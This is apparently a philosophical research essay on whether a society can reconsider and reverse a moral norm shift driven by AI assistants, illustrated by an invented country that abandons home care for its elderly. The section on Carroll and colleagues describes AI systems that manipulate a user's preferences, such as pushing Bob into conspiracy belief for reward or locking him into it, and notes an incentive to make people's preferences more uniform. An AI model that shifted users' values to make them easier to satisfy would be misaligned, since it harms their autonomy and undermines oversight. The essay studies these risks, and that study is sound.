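Mill's argument is about opinions, but later liberal philosophers made the ability to revise one's values part of being a free citizen. Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, attributes to every citizen a capacity "to form, to revise, and rationally to pursue" a conception of the good. This conception is a person's view of what is valuable in life, together with the attachments and religious or philosophical beliefs that give it meaning. Citizens count as free partly because they regard one another as able to change this conception on reasonable grounds if they wish. Rawls presents this as an idea implicit in the public culture of a democracy, so a survey showing that few people change their deepest values would not refute it.

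The capacity to reconsider one's values also does not require being weakly committed to them. Rawls accepts that some people find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from certain convictions, and that a person whose aims change suddenly may say she is no longer the same person. But he holds that what he calls her public identity stays the same. A daughter who could never send her father away therefore has this capacity as much as anyone else. A state that made her standing as a citizen depend on keeping or dropping that conviction would fail to respect her capacity to reconsider it.

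The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka grounds a similar idea, rational revisability, in people's interest in leading a good life. According to *The Problem with Liberalism*, a commentary on his work, this interest requires that each person be able to choose and revise her own conception of a good life. He names two preconditions. People need the resources and liberties to live by their beliefs about value, which rules out society enforcing its morals on them. They must also be free to examine those beliefs in light of "whatever information, examples, and arguments our culture can provide".

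The last few words limit the materials for revision to what a person's own culture provides. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* calls this restriction curious and observes that it seems to ask for less than Rawls does, who requires only that the grounds for revision be reasonable. In the country that has forgotten the case for home care, citizens may examine their beliefs using everything their culture provides, but that no longer includes the case for home care. They satisfy the precondition as worded and still can't reconsider. Kymlicka's purpose was to show why belonging to a culture matters to individual freedom, and the wording suits that purpose. It also supports a worry he was not addressing, that if people revise their values with materials from their culture, an influence that narrows the culture narrows what all of them can revise.

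Rational revisability is a capacity of individuals, and some critics regard it as a liberal ideal that other traditions need not share. It does not explain how a society revises its shared norms. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson address this in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the opening chapter of *Why Deliberative Democracy?* Under deliberative democracy, as they define it, citizens are free and equal, and they and the politicians who represent them defend each decision to one another by giving reasons that everyone can understand and accept. These decisions, which they call provisional, bind everyone for now but remain open to challenge later.

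Gutmann and Thompson give two reasons for keeping decisions provisional. Human understanding is imperfect, so a decision that looks sound today may look worse after later evidence. Most political decisions also leave some people opposed, and those people are more likely to accept the result if they have a chance of changing it. The second reason holds even if the decision was right. In the case of the care homes, it means families who still believe in home care have a claim to keep being heard, whatever the evidence about falls and infections.

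A moral conclusion can be provisional without being constantly in dispute. Gutmann and Thompson say that nobody has to reargue slavery every generation, because its rejection has survived challenge and there is no reason to think it would fail today. People can also reconsider a decision whose effects they can't undo. Gutmann and Thompson treat the 2003 American attack on Iraq as irreversible, but they value the continuing argument about it because a reappraisal can lead to different choices later.

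Gutmann and Thompson's account fits laws better than moral norms. A legislature passes a law on a known date, and a later one can repeal it. Nobody voted for the new view of care homes, so no institution is responsible for reconsidering it, and people in the invented country gave their reasons mostly in private, to an assistant. The debate they describe would need a public occasion before it could begin.

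### Receptivity and reactivity

A person can have a capacity and never use it, which makes a capacity harder to identify than an action. Fischer and Ravizza address this problem in *Responsibility and Control*, where they ask when someone is morally responsible for what she does. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) summarises their answer, which is that she is responsible when her action comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation, habit or compulsion. To judge whether it responds to reasons, one imagines the same process operating in circumstances that give sufficient reason to act differently, and asks what would happen.

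The test requires both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and then conduct. Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to be regular, meaning that the reasons a person would recognise form an understandable pattern. A person fails this requirement if she sees that $5 million is too much for a ticket but doesn't see that $6 million is too much. Reactivity need only be weak, meaning that in at least one possible circumstance the process would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They set a lower standard for reactivity because people who see what they ought to do and don't do it are often still to blame.

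A society needs access and skill to be receptive to the case for an old norm, and freedom and institutions to react to it. The requirement of regularity is useful because it exposes cases where people are receptive to some reasons but not others. Suppose citizens would reconsider care homes on learning of infections, thefts or falls, but would ignore even strong evidence of loneliness. If the assistants also leave out loneliness, there is reason to suspect that their influence produced the gap.

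Weak reactivity, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* reports that the philosopher Alfred Mele objected to it even as a condition of individual responsibility. It would exclude almost nothing if applied to norms, because a country that would return to home care only if every care home burnt down would satisfy it. Retained capacity needs something closer to regularity in both halves, so that practice is more likely to change when citizens recognise a stronger case for changing it.

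The word "own" explains why the skill to weigh the case must not depend on the source of the change. Suppose the assistants keep up with research and would start recommending home care if the evidence favoured it. The country's practice would then respond to reasons, perhaps better than it ever did, but the process that responded to them would belong to the companies. Citizens who couldn't check the advice could not tell whether it had changed because of new evidence or a new business plan, and would follow it either way.

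### From a person to a society

Fischer and Ravizza's account is about persons, and extending it to a society is a further step, because a society has no single mind that could recognise a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a long dispute over whether groups themselves can be morally responsible or only their members can. Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, argues that governments, universities and corporations can maintain and express moral positions, and so be fit targets of praise and blame, without being moral agents, because moral agency requires the ability to recognise moral reasons and react reflexively to them. Even this argument doesn't cover the invented country, which has a government but consists mostly of families who never decided anything together.

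A claim about retained capacity can avoid most of that dispute because it is not a judgment of blame. It depends on facts about individuals and the connections between them.

| Part | A person has it if | A society has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Access | she has met the case for the old norm, put by someone who takes it seriously | most people would come across such a case in the ordinary course of life |
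| Skill | she can test advice against a second, independent source | independent judges exist and people have grounds for trusting them |
| Freedom | she can say she disagrees, and act on it, without serious loss | dissenters can find each other and argue in public |
| Institutions | she can arrange home care if persuaded | people can learn that others have changed their minds, and laws and services can follow |

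The right-hand column does not follow from the middle one. Even if every citizen met every condition in the middle column, the norm could stand indefinitely if each believed that the others were content with care homes. A society also does not need every citizen to meet those conditions. If a ministry read inspection reports carefully and adjusted its subsidies, and families copied one another, practice might follow the evidence although hardly anyone had thought about it. Whether that is enough depends on how far a few people can reconsider the norm for everyone else.

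### Whether a few can hold the capacity for everyone

Having a capacity is different from having the opportunity to use it. A daughter may be fully able to weigh the case for home care but have no time to do so, because the hospital needs the bed and she must find a place for her father by Friday. Similarly, everyone in a country might be disposed to respond to the case if they heard it, yet never hear it. An account that defines receptiveness by what people would do in other circumstances would still count them as receptive. Mill would not be satisfied with that, since he insists that facts and arguments have to be brought before the mind and that the means of correcting errors must be "constantly at hand". Gutmann and Thompson likewise ask who has the right "(and effective opportunity)" to deliberate.

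Retained capacity, as the four parts define it, therefore includes a standing opportunity for the society to reconsider, but not time for each family to do so at each decision. It does not require anyone to take the opportunity. People who could reopen the question but choose not to still have the capacity, though they may lose it later, because abilities tend to fade when nobody uses them. Mill describes what usually happens once a creed has won. Its holders inherit it instead of adopting it, they stop listening to arguments against it, and "both teachers and learners go to sleep at their post".

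Few societies could have every citizen study every abandoned norm, so they might leave the work to specialists. In the invented country these might be historians of the family, nurses who trained before the shift, or the fifth of the population that kept nursing its parents throughout. Mill considers a similar proposal, that ordinary people need not be able to answer objections as long as somebody can. His example is the Catholic Church of his day, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them but mostly forbade the laity to read them. He says this gave the clergy more mental culture than the laity but no more mental freedom.

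Mill argues that even if specialists are left to answer objections on everyone's behalf, they can't know they have answered one unless those who hold it may state it freely and say whether the answer satisfies them. He himself believes that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that isn't self-evident. Hearing the argument protects the ninety-nine, and he expects it to do the most good to calm bystanders and little to committed partisans.

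A minority can thus preserve the reasons, and much of the skill, for everyone. The public must be able to reach this minority and have some ground for trusting it, and the minority must not take its own view from the assistants. Gutmann and Thompson hold that citizens may rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, provided there is independent reason to trust them, such as a good record or rival experts with cause to scrutinise them. Historians of the family might meet that standard if they disagreed with one another in public, but a single institute funded by the companies would not.

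The freedom to reconsider cannot be delegated in the same way. If only licensed historians may argue for home care, everyone else has lost that freedom. Specialists also cannot complete the change for everyone else, because a norm exists only if enough people follow it and expect others to do so. A few informed people can reopen the question, but most of the population must be able to hear them and act.

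### Steering a change and judging it afterwards

Everything so far concerns a society that looks back on a finished shift. Ammann's criterion of legitimacy applies while the shift is going on, because it depends on how far a person can still slow, halt or redirect a change in her values. Daniel could have stopped listening to jazz in any week, but the cult attacked Elsa's ability to stop, even if she chose her first meetings freely.

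Ammann uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea of proleptic reasons to explain what guides a person towards a value she does not yet have. These reasons rest on an early and partial grasp of some good. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something gave him a reason to continue and a rough idea of what he was looking for. Most families in the invented country were asking about a fall or a quarrel, and had no similar inkling of a better view of filial duty that they hoped to reach.

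Someone who steers a change still judges with at least some of her earlier values and can refuse the next step without restoring anything, whereas someone who reconsiders afterwards has already changed and may need to rebuild what the change removed. A person can have either ability without the other. Children can do little to halt or redirect their moral upbringing, yet most people think an upbringing acceptable if the child grows into an adult who can question it. Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point and still wants to test it on cases that include parenting and education. Conversely, suppose a man lets an assistant settle small moral questions for him, then larger ones. He could stop at every step but never wants to, and after some years he can't weigh such questions without the assistant, so he can't reconsider the change he steered.

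The steering that makes Daniel's change legitimate also had no counterpart when the society's norm changed. A citizen who closed the assistant would have halted the change in one household at most. The companies or the government would have had to notice the change and ask citizens about it before slowing it on their behalf. The ability to reconsider may be the only part of Ammann's idea that citizens can still have once such a shift is complete.

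*Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, a doctoral thesis by Kelters (2022), also connects the process of moral change with its aftermath. Moral dispositions here are the parts of a person's psychology that determine how she acts in moral situations. Kelters argues that, other things being equal, a change in these dispositions is always better if reasons she perceives as relevant influence it, better still if more such reasons do, and worse if none does. He calls this the rationalizability requirement and supports it with thought experiments that vary only the method of influence. If the requirement is right, it refutes what he calls instrumentalism, the view that only results matter in judging an influence. He uses the requirement to assess advertising, brainwashing, nudging and the biomedical improvement of moral character.

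Kelters's requirement concerns how a disposition changed, but it also bears on whether the disposition can change again. Suppose one daughter came to favour care homes because she believed that trained staff prevent falls. If the staff leave, she has a reason to reconsider. Another came to favour them because she had heard them mentioned so often that they seemed natural. Her view didn't depend on the staff, so news about them is less likely to change it. This is only a tendency, since people persuaded by reasons can later forget them, and people moved by a nudge may remain fully able to reconsider.

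The assistants would largely meet this requirement, because they gave reasons that people found relevant. But many families will have changed their view partly because other families had. What other people do is a reason to conform, but at best weak evidence that it is right. A shift that spreads mainly by conformity can leave many people approving of something without being able to give any other reason for it.

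### When people stop noticing what they have lost

Ammann also worries that an influence may prevent people from changing their values legitimately. She argues that this harms them even when nobody forces a bad value on them. A society that systematically kept its members from exploring new values would be authoritarian, whether freedom means protection from arbitrary power or having a real part in shaping one's own life. She adds, in the spirit of Mill, that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should preserve the means of changing their minds.

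The mechanism Ammann describes builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse. People's values guide their attention. When they express a value as a measure, such as a student's average grade, the line between what counts and what doesn't becomes sharper. The measure rarely captures everything they cared about. Average grades, for example, leave out curiosity and civic duty. This would do little harm if people kept noticing and correcting for what the measure leaves out, an ability Ammann calls "error metabolism", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. But the measure narrows their attention, so they notice less. The measured values come to dominate their decisions, and the others weaken and may disappear.

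Ammann expects AI to strengthen this in two ways. A system that sorts job applications by a firm's stated criteria will apply them more consistently than a person would, and it won't discover halfway through, as a human recruiter might, that the firm should be looking for something else. Similar systems can also work in many parts of life at once. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on a fixed list of someone's existing values makes that person less likely to find a new value.

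Suppose the assistants in the invented country compare care arrangements by falls, medication errors and hours of strain on the family. All three matter, and most care homes do better on them than most daughters who look after a parent. After ten years, families use the same measures. These leave out a father's wish to die in the room where he was married, and in time people find it hard to say why it should count. Access and skill have weakened together, though nobody has hidden an argument or punished a dissenter. People can still read the old case for care at home, but they no longer see what it is about.

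In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, experience keeps correcting people no matter how strongly an outdated assistant holds them back. Value collapse weakens that correction. If narrowed attention halves *w*, the strength of the correction, a person's lag behind steadily changing conditions doubles, even with the same assistant and rate of change. Tomašev and colleagues hold *w* fixed, so their model would understate the delay wherever Ammann is right.

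Ammann accepts that explicit measures are useful, since without grades it would be hard to compare students across subjects, and she doesn't claim that measuring always narrows attention. In a case from Gutmann and Thompson, people noticed what a measure had missed. In the early 1990s, Oregon ranked several hundred medical treatments for its publicly funded health care, mainly by cost and benefit, and capping a tooth ranked well above removing an appendix. The public outcry was so strong that no official could keep defending the list. After community meetings, the commission in charge produced a revised ranking that most observers thought better, and the legislature found more money. However, the poor citizens whom the list affected were largely absent from the process, which was a serious fault.

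The outcry was possible because people knew, independently of the ranking, that a burst appendix matters more than a tooth. Whether a similar outcry could happen in the invented country depends on how many of its citizens still have such knowledge about home care. By year thirty, few of the people deciding where a parent should live will have seen anyone grow old at home.

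## Would anyone want to go back?

People who can no longer see what an old norm protected are unlikely to miss it, so the wish to go back may fade along with the ability to reconsider. But either can survive without the other. A country might preserve every argument for home care even though those arguments no longer persuade anyone there. Or thousands of people might long for the old arrangement without being able to say why.

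"Somebody would want to go back" can mean three things. Some people may want the old norm now (the present wish). Some may not want it now but would if they thought the matter through (the considered wish). And the people who lived under the old norm, with the values they had then, might want it back if they could see what replaced it (the former wish).

### Three wishes in one country

People's present wishes are the easiest to find out about, because we can ask them. In year ten of the invented country, a fifth of the population still nurses its parents at home, and some will say that everybody should. A daughter who nurses her father because she thinks it is her own duty may be glad that the neighbours leave other families alone. She wants the practice without the norm. Her father's friends in the care home may want the norm but have no intention of nursing anyone. If we asked people only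 whether they would rather look after their own parents, we would count the daughter as wanting the norm back and miss her father's friends, who do want it.

Whether people would want an old norm back after reflection depends on what they learn while reflecting. A son might approve of care homes because his mother stopped falling when she moved into one. If he spent a month with a family that nurses at home, and heard from care home residents how long the evenings are, he might come to want the old norm of home care. A woman who misses that norm might change her mind after reading the diary her aunt kept while nursing two parents. So a poll could find a majority against home care in a country where most people would favor it after reflection, or the reverse. The same person might also reach different conclusions depending on what she read first, in which case there is no single answer to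 what she "would" want.

In year zero nearly everyone thought that sending a parent away was neglect, so the former wish is strong. But it is strong after almost any norm shift, because a norm shift, as defined here, replaces a rule that most people followed and approved. We therefore learn little about this particular change from finding it. We also have to decide how much to tell these earlier people. They would be appalled if they saw only the care homes, but some would change their minds if they also saw the figures on falls, and by then we would be asking about the considered wish.

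| | Year ten | Year thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Present wish | At most about a fifth of the population | At most about a twentieth |
| Considered wish | Possibly common, since most adults remember both arrangements | Harder to say, since the young never saw the old arrangement |
| Former wish | Nearly all who were adults in year zero, now over thirty | The same people, now over fifty; the young have no earlier view to consult |

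If a reversibility condition required that someone now wants to go back, one stubborn person could satisfy it. If it required a sizeable minority, it would rule out changes for being too widely accepted, including the abolition of slavery, which hardly anyone wants undone. The wish to go back matters more because its absence can hold a norm in place as firmly as any law.

### A state that people could leave but won't

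MacAskill considers this possibility in his essay for Forethought on what it means for a society to be locked in. The phrase suggests a state nobody can escape. He objects that this leaves out powerful people who keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely. They could change their views and alter the society, but "it's just that they won't", and he regards these as some of the central cases the term should cover. The same objection applies to ordinary citizens. In year ten, the invented country's parliament could vote for a home-care subsidy, and the only obstacle is that hardly any voter wants one.

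Defining lock-in by persistence avoids the objection. *what is lock in*, a post that collects definitions, includes one that counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. It also includes a narrower definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, which requires a single worldwide decision-maker that is an AGI with unchanging values.

MacAskill finds persistence hard to define, because one has to say how much a society may change while remaining in the same state. A permissive answer counts things that are not lock-in, while a strict one leaves out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, whose condition keeps changing within a fixed range. Defining lock-in by persistence also leaves out turning points. Suppose either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government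 might change greatly over the following centuries, yet which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

The best definition of lock-in MacAskill knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability. The paper defines global value lock-in in the same way. Before it, powerful actors might adopt many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

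This definition leaves out what anybody is able to do. Suppose a well-informed observer in year zero gives home care an even chance of being the country's norm a century later, and by year six puts the chance at 3% (both figures are invented). The country's norm became locked in at some point between those years, perhaps while most families were still nursing at home. The definition doesn't specify how large the fall in uncertainty must be, so MacAskill treats lock-in as a matter of degree. It also covers good and bad cases alike. If everyone in a society has examined a cruel practice and rejected it for good, an observer has as little doubt about its future as she would if a dictator had forbidden discussion of it.

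MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI would more likely have citizens who sincerely endorse it than citizens who secretly dislike their rulers, because the rulers could choose the citizens' preferences. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, which people design, and with enough technology rulers could choose the preferences of human children too. Such a regime would not need surveillance, since its rulers could be certain that nobody would rebel. Its citizens would have no present wish to go back, and no considered wish either if the designers had been thorough. They would also have no former wish, because they would never have had any other values.

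The same could happen without a dictator. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress depends on a similar turnover, parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress by passing on norms they sincerely believed in.

People might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill expects that they will probably be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and he worries about preferences that protect themselves. For example, someone might choose to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that preference. Anyone who later proposed leaving the teacher would have to persuade someone who doesn't want to change their mind. Ordinary commitment can be similar. A daughter who nurses her father may hope never to become a person who would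 stop, but exhaustion or a good argument might still change her. In another of MacAskill's examples, a zealot chooses to be so certain of a belief that no new evidence could rationally change it.

### Conviction and sour grapes

People who don't want to go back may have good reason. Patients don't ask for surgery without anaesthetic, and the obvious explanation is that they are right. But people who have merely adjusted to their circumstances can be just as content, so their contentment doesn't show that the change was good.

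The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of such adjustment in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person's wants shift to fit what she can have, without her choosing or noticing it. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want something else, and from learning, as when someone who has lived in both town and country finds she prefers the country. He uses the fable against utilitarians who take people's wants as given. If the fox lost interest in the grapes only because he couldn't have them, his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

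The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied similar reasoning to poverty and the position of women. A woman who has never had schooling or property may say she is content without them. A government that measured justice by contentment would see no reason to offer her either.

The invented country's history only partly matches the fable. In the early years anyone can still choose home care, so families change their view because of the assistants' advice, not because home care is unavailable. By year thirty there are few spare rooms and few home nurses. A man who decides then that he never wanted his mother at home may have reasoned well, repeated what he has always heard, or adjusted to living in a small flat, and he probably couldn't tell which.

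Elster suggests a way to tell whether a preference came from experience or from adjustment. Preferences learned by experience tend to last, whereas those formed by adjustment tend to reverse when the missing option returns. The government could therefore build the rooms, pay the nurses and see whether families switch to home care. The result would be hard to interpret, because some families would switch for the wage. A preference that began as an adjustment may also have become genuine after forty years.

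Some philosophers deny that adjustment discredits a preference. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that people can have good reason to act on wants they acquired this way. Someone who goes blind and comes to love the radio has built a sensible life, and telling him that his pleasure doesn't count would be insulting. Nussbaum identifies the troubling cases by checking what people are content to lack against a list of things that any decent human life requires, such as bodily health and the freedom to plan one's own life. This works well where the list is convincing, but it judges the outcome, whereas legitimacy concerns how the change came about.

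### Asking people about their own values

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) suggests a test that looks at people's attitudes to their desires rather than at the desires themselves. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting that desire to move one to act. He imagines two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is glad of his and would try to renew it if it faded. When they take the drug, the first acts on a desire he rejects and the second on one he has made his own. In the invented country, the test would pick out a son who sends his mother away to save money and wishes money mattered less to him.

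Frankfurt's test would not pick out people whose approval somebody else produced, because he accepted that it makes no difference how a person came to have the desires she identifies with. MacAskill's religious follower therefore passes easily, since wanting to keep the preference was part of what he chose, and so do the designed citizens. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson also asked why higher-order wants should have any special authority, since they are only more wants. If each needs approval from another above it, the approvals never end. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question remains. That may well describe how people stop questioning their desires, but a person can also stop because someone has trained her to.

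In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted had she attended to it, provided that nothing impaired her ability to reflect and she was not deceiving herself. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the value on considering how she came to hold it. Suppose a researcher shows the son his forty conversations with the assistant about his mother. Nearly all of them mention falls and strain, and two mention loneliness. If he still thinks the care home was right, he has a better claim to call that view his own than he did before he saw the record. If he feels cheated, the view was less his own than he supposed.

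Christman's question can mislead in both directions. People may disown a good value because its history embarrasses them. A man who learns that his concern for animals began as an attempt to impress a colleague may be mortified, but that doesn't make the concern any worse. People may also accept a bad history because the influence taught them to accept it. Ammann's cult member Elsa might say that pressure and drugs were a kindness, since they brought her to jazz. Christman's requirement that reflection be unimpaired deals with the drugs, but it deals less well with influence that leaves a person's reasoning intact and changes what she counts as a reason. For example, families who have learnt to compare care by falls, medication errors and hours of strain could study the assistants' whole record and admire it, because the advice did well on those measures.

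Both tests run into a regress. Whoever judges the change uses values that the change may have given her, and appealing to a deeper or better-informed self raises the same doubt about that self. But the old norm's defenders also got their values from somewhere. The citizens of year zero, who would call care homes neglect, learnt to do so from parents, priests and gossip. If values were disqualified because they had a cause, nobody on either side could judge any moral change.

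A more limited doubt remains about how much the influence being judged has shaped the views used to judge it. Finley's weeks of jazz videos presumably didn't change Finley's views on manipulation, so if Finley learns how the recommender worked and doesn't mind, that is fairly good evidence that the influence was harmless. Elsa's cult, by contrast, shaped her opinion of the cult. The assistants fall somewhere in between. Their users' approval becomes weaker evidence as users consult them on more subjects, especially if one of those subjects is whether assistants have too much influence.

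### Whose standpoint should judge

Even if every available standpoint is partial, one can still ask which to use. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt the earlier self's judgment. Some experiences teach a person what she could not have known without them and also change what she cares about. In Paul's best-known example, someone can choose to become a vampire. Her friends have already done it and say they love it, but they are vampires now, and she can't tell from outside how she would value their life. Paul makes the same point about having a first child. She concludes that people can't make such choices in the ordinary way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they expect to value most. They can instead choose based on whether they want to find out who they would become.

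Citizens in year zero were better informed about changing their view of care homes than Paul's chooser is about becoming a vampire. Anyone could have visited a good care home, and much of the disagreement was about what children owe their parents, which people can understand without a new kind of experience. Paul's example is more useful as a warning about the later citizens. Everyone who has been through the change recommends it, but they might do so even if it had changed their values without improving them.

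Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) gives several selves a say. He proposes that a person whose values may change should evaluate her options by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. An invented case shows how the weights matter. A woman rates life under the home-care norm at 7 out of 10, and would always do so if nothing changed. She now rates life under the care-home norm at 2, but after the change she would rate it at 9. If her selves from before the change have a total weight of *p*, the change scores

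2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 7*p*,

which is more than 7 whenever *p* is below two sevenths. If every year counts equally, and she has ten years before the change and forty after it, *p* is 0.2 and the change wins. If she has only ten years after it, *p* is 0.5 and the old norm wins.

The method does not specify the weights, and a person's views about them may change along with her other values, so she could apply it in year zero and again in year ten and reach opposite conclusions. It also assumes that her rating of 2 and her later rating of 9 are on the same scale. If every year gets equal weight, the method favours influence that works early and leaves people delighted, even if they would have dreaded it beforehand.

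In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI system would do if it served one or another of a person's selves. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent acts step by step to collect as much reward as it can. The function that scores each step is usually fixed, but in their version it depends on the person's state of mind, which the system can alter.

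Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is a man called Bob, whose system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores each step of doing nothing at 10 and each step of conspiracy content at −100. Seeing the content turns him into a believer, who scores each step with it at 100 and each step without it at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his old self. They compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, and five of them give these results.

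| Whose scores count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The self living through each step | Always shows Bob conspiracy theories, if it will deal with him for at least three steps |
| The self at the end | Shows them even if there is only one step |
| The self at the start | Leaves a sceptical Bob alone, but always shows them to a Bob who starts as a believer |
| The self Bob would have been without the system | Leaves him alone |
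| Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | Leaves him alone |

Over three steps, showing Bob the theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 when each step is judged by the self who lives through it, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. His two later selves outweigh the one who was horrified, much as forty years outweighed ten in the Pettigrew example.

Serving the self at the start can produce what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, even though it looks safer. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will turn him back into one whenever he drifts away. Asking him again later may not help, since a believer will say he wants to stay one. Requiring that every self do at least as well as it would without the system prevents this, but often only inaction meets that requirement. In the invented country, the requirement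 would probably rule out the advice that changed the norm, because that advice made things worse by the values of year zero.

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she scores it at 100 and wants nudges even for the times when she will be tired. All her numbers match Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers treats the two alike, and a rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the system from nudging Diana. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone and, less confidently, that it should nudge Diana. If they are right, knowing what each self would want is not enough to decide which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues grant that a fuller description might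 tell the two cases apart, but they doubt that anyone could put everything relevant into the model in practice. For a norm shift, the missing information would include how people were influenced, such as whether they were given reasons or frightened.

That work dates from 2024 and treats one person at a time, though the model was expected to extend to whole societies. Researchers have since turned to groups but have not agreed on whose standpoint to judge from. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) observes that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to manipulate people. In the invented country, that incentive would work against the fifth of the population who still prefer home care. In 2026, Tomašev and colleagues modelled a whole population and avoided choosing a judge by scoring people's values on how well they suit conditions,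 not on whether they are right.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that we must understand the mechanism behind a change before deciding whether an AI should follow it. People's later choices deserve more weight if they reflect well-formed preferences. This agrees with the lesson of Bob and Diana, but someone still has to decide which preferences are well formed.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the requirement that every possible self do at least as well would often recommend doing nothing. Their own test of reflective endorsement uses the self at the end of the period, so its result depends on when the period ends. Families still uneasy about care homes in year two might reject a change that they would endorse in year ten. Kanwal and Tran suggest that one could instead require endorsement over a span of time.

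Kanwal and Tran propose limits on influence that do not depend on anyone's approval. They would cap how far a system may move people's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, both at each step and in total. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would have done. In the invented country, a cap on each step alone might allow ten years of slow drift, so the total needs a cap too. Such a cap favors the old norm, whether or not that norm deserves an advantage. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already contain harms such as discrimination.

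## What a way back is worth

Limits on influence have a drawback, because slowing a change also delays any good it would have done. Keeping a change reversible has drawbacks too. For example, the invented country would have to keep building spare rooms and training home nurses that few families use. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the society gains from being able to go back. Environmental economists have a method for valuing this kind of possibility, and applying it to norms shows what a way back can be worth and where the method fails.

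### Keeping a choice open

The method goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, which Sunstein retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the authorities must either preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Logging is effectively permanent, but authorities who preserve the forest this year can still log it next year. If they expect to know more by then about what the forest is worth, they give up the chance to use that knowledge by logging now. Arrow and Fisher conclude that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, arguing that planners who compare projects only by their expected value today will tend to commit to irreversible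 ones too early. The option value of a choice is the expected gain from keeping it open until more is known.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple formula for two periods. Let θ stand for what the authorities don't yet know, and let *B*(0, θ) and *B*(1, θ) be the second-period benefits of preserving and of developing. The option value is

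E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]},

where E means the expected value. The left half is what the authorities can expect if they learn θ and then choose. The right half is what they can expect if they must choose on today's estimates. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the answer can always make the choice she would have made without it. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It does depend on learning, since Fisher notes that an option to postpone is worth something only if the decision maker finds out more by waiting.

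### A norm that may be wrong

Suppose, for example, that people adopt a new norm, and consider the next two periods, with life under the old norm scored as 0. The new norm is worth +30 a period if it is right and −50 if it is wrong, and the chance that it is right is 0.7. Its expected value is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 a period, or 12 in total if it is permanent. If people always discover an error after the first period and return to the old norm, the expected value of the second period is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 0 = 21, and the total is 6 + 21 = 27. Being able to undo the norm is therefore worth 27 − 12 = 15.

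A country that can't reverse the norm might prefer to wait. If it could learn from a neighbouring country's experience, it could keep the old norm for one period and adopt the new one only if it proved right. That plan is worth 21, more than adopting the new norm permanently at once. But if people can judge a norm only by living under it, they learn nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth only 6. Adopting the norm with a reliable way back is worth more than waiting in either case. It also makes sense at lower odds, since a permanent norm is worth adopting only if its chance of being right is above 62.5%, but the threshold falls to about 45% if people always correct mistakes.

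The figure of 15 assumes that correction never fails. In practice, reversal must be feasible, people must notice the error, and someone must want to act on it. These conditions correspond roughly to causal reversibility, the parts of retained capacity that let people recognise reasons, and the wish to go back. Suppose their chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, each given that the norm is wrong and the earlier conditions hold. The way back is then worth 15 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.7.

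| Case | Value of the new norm over two periods | Part due to the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 12 | 0 |
| Errors always found and undone | 27 | 15 |
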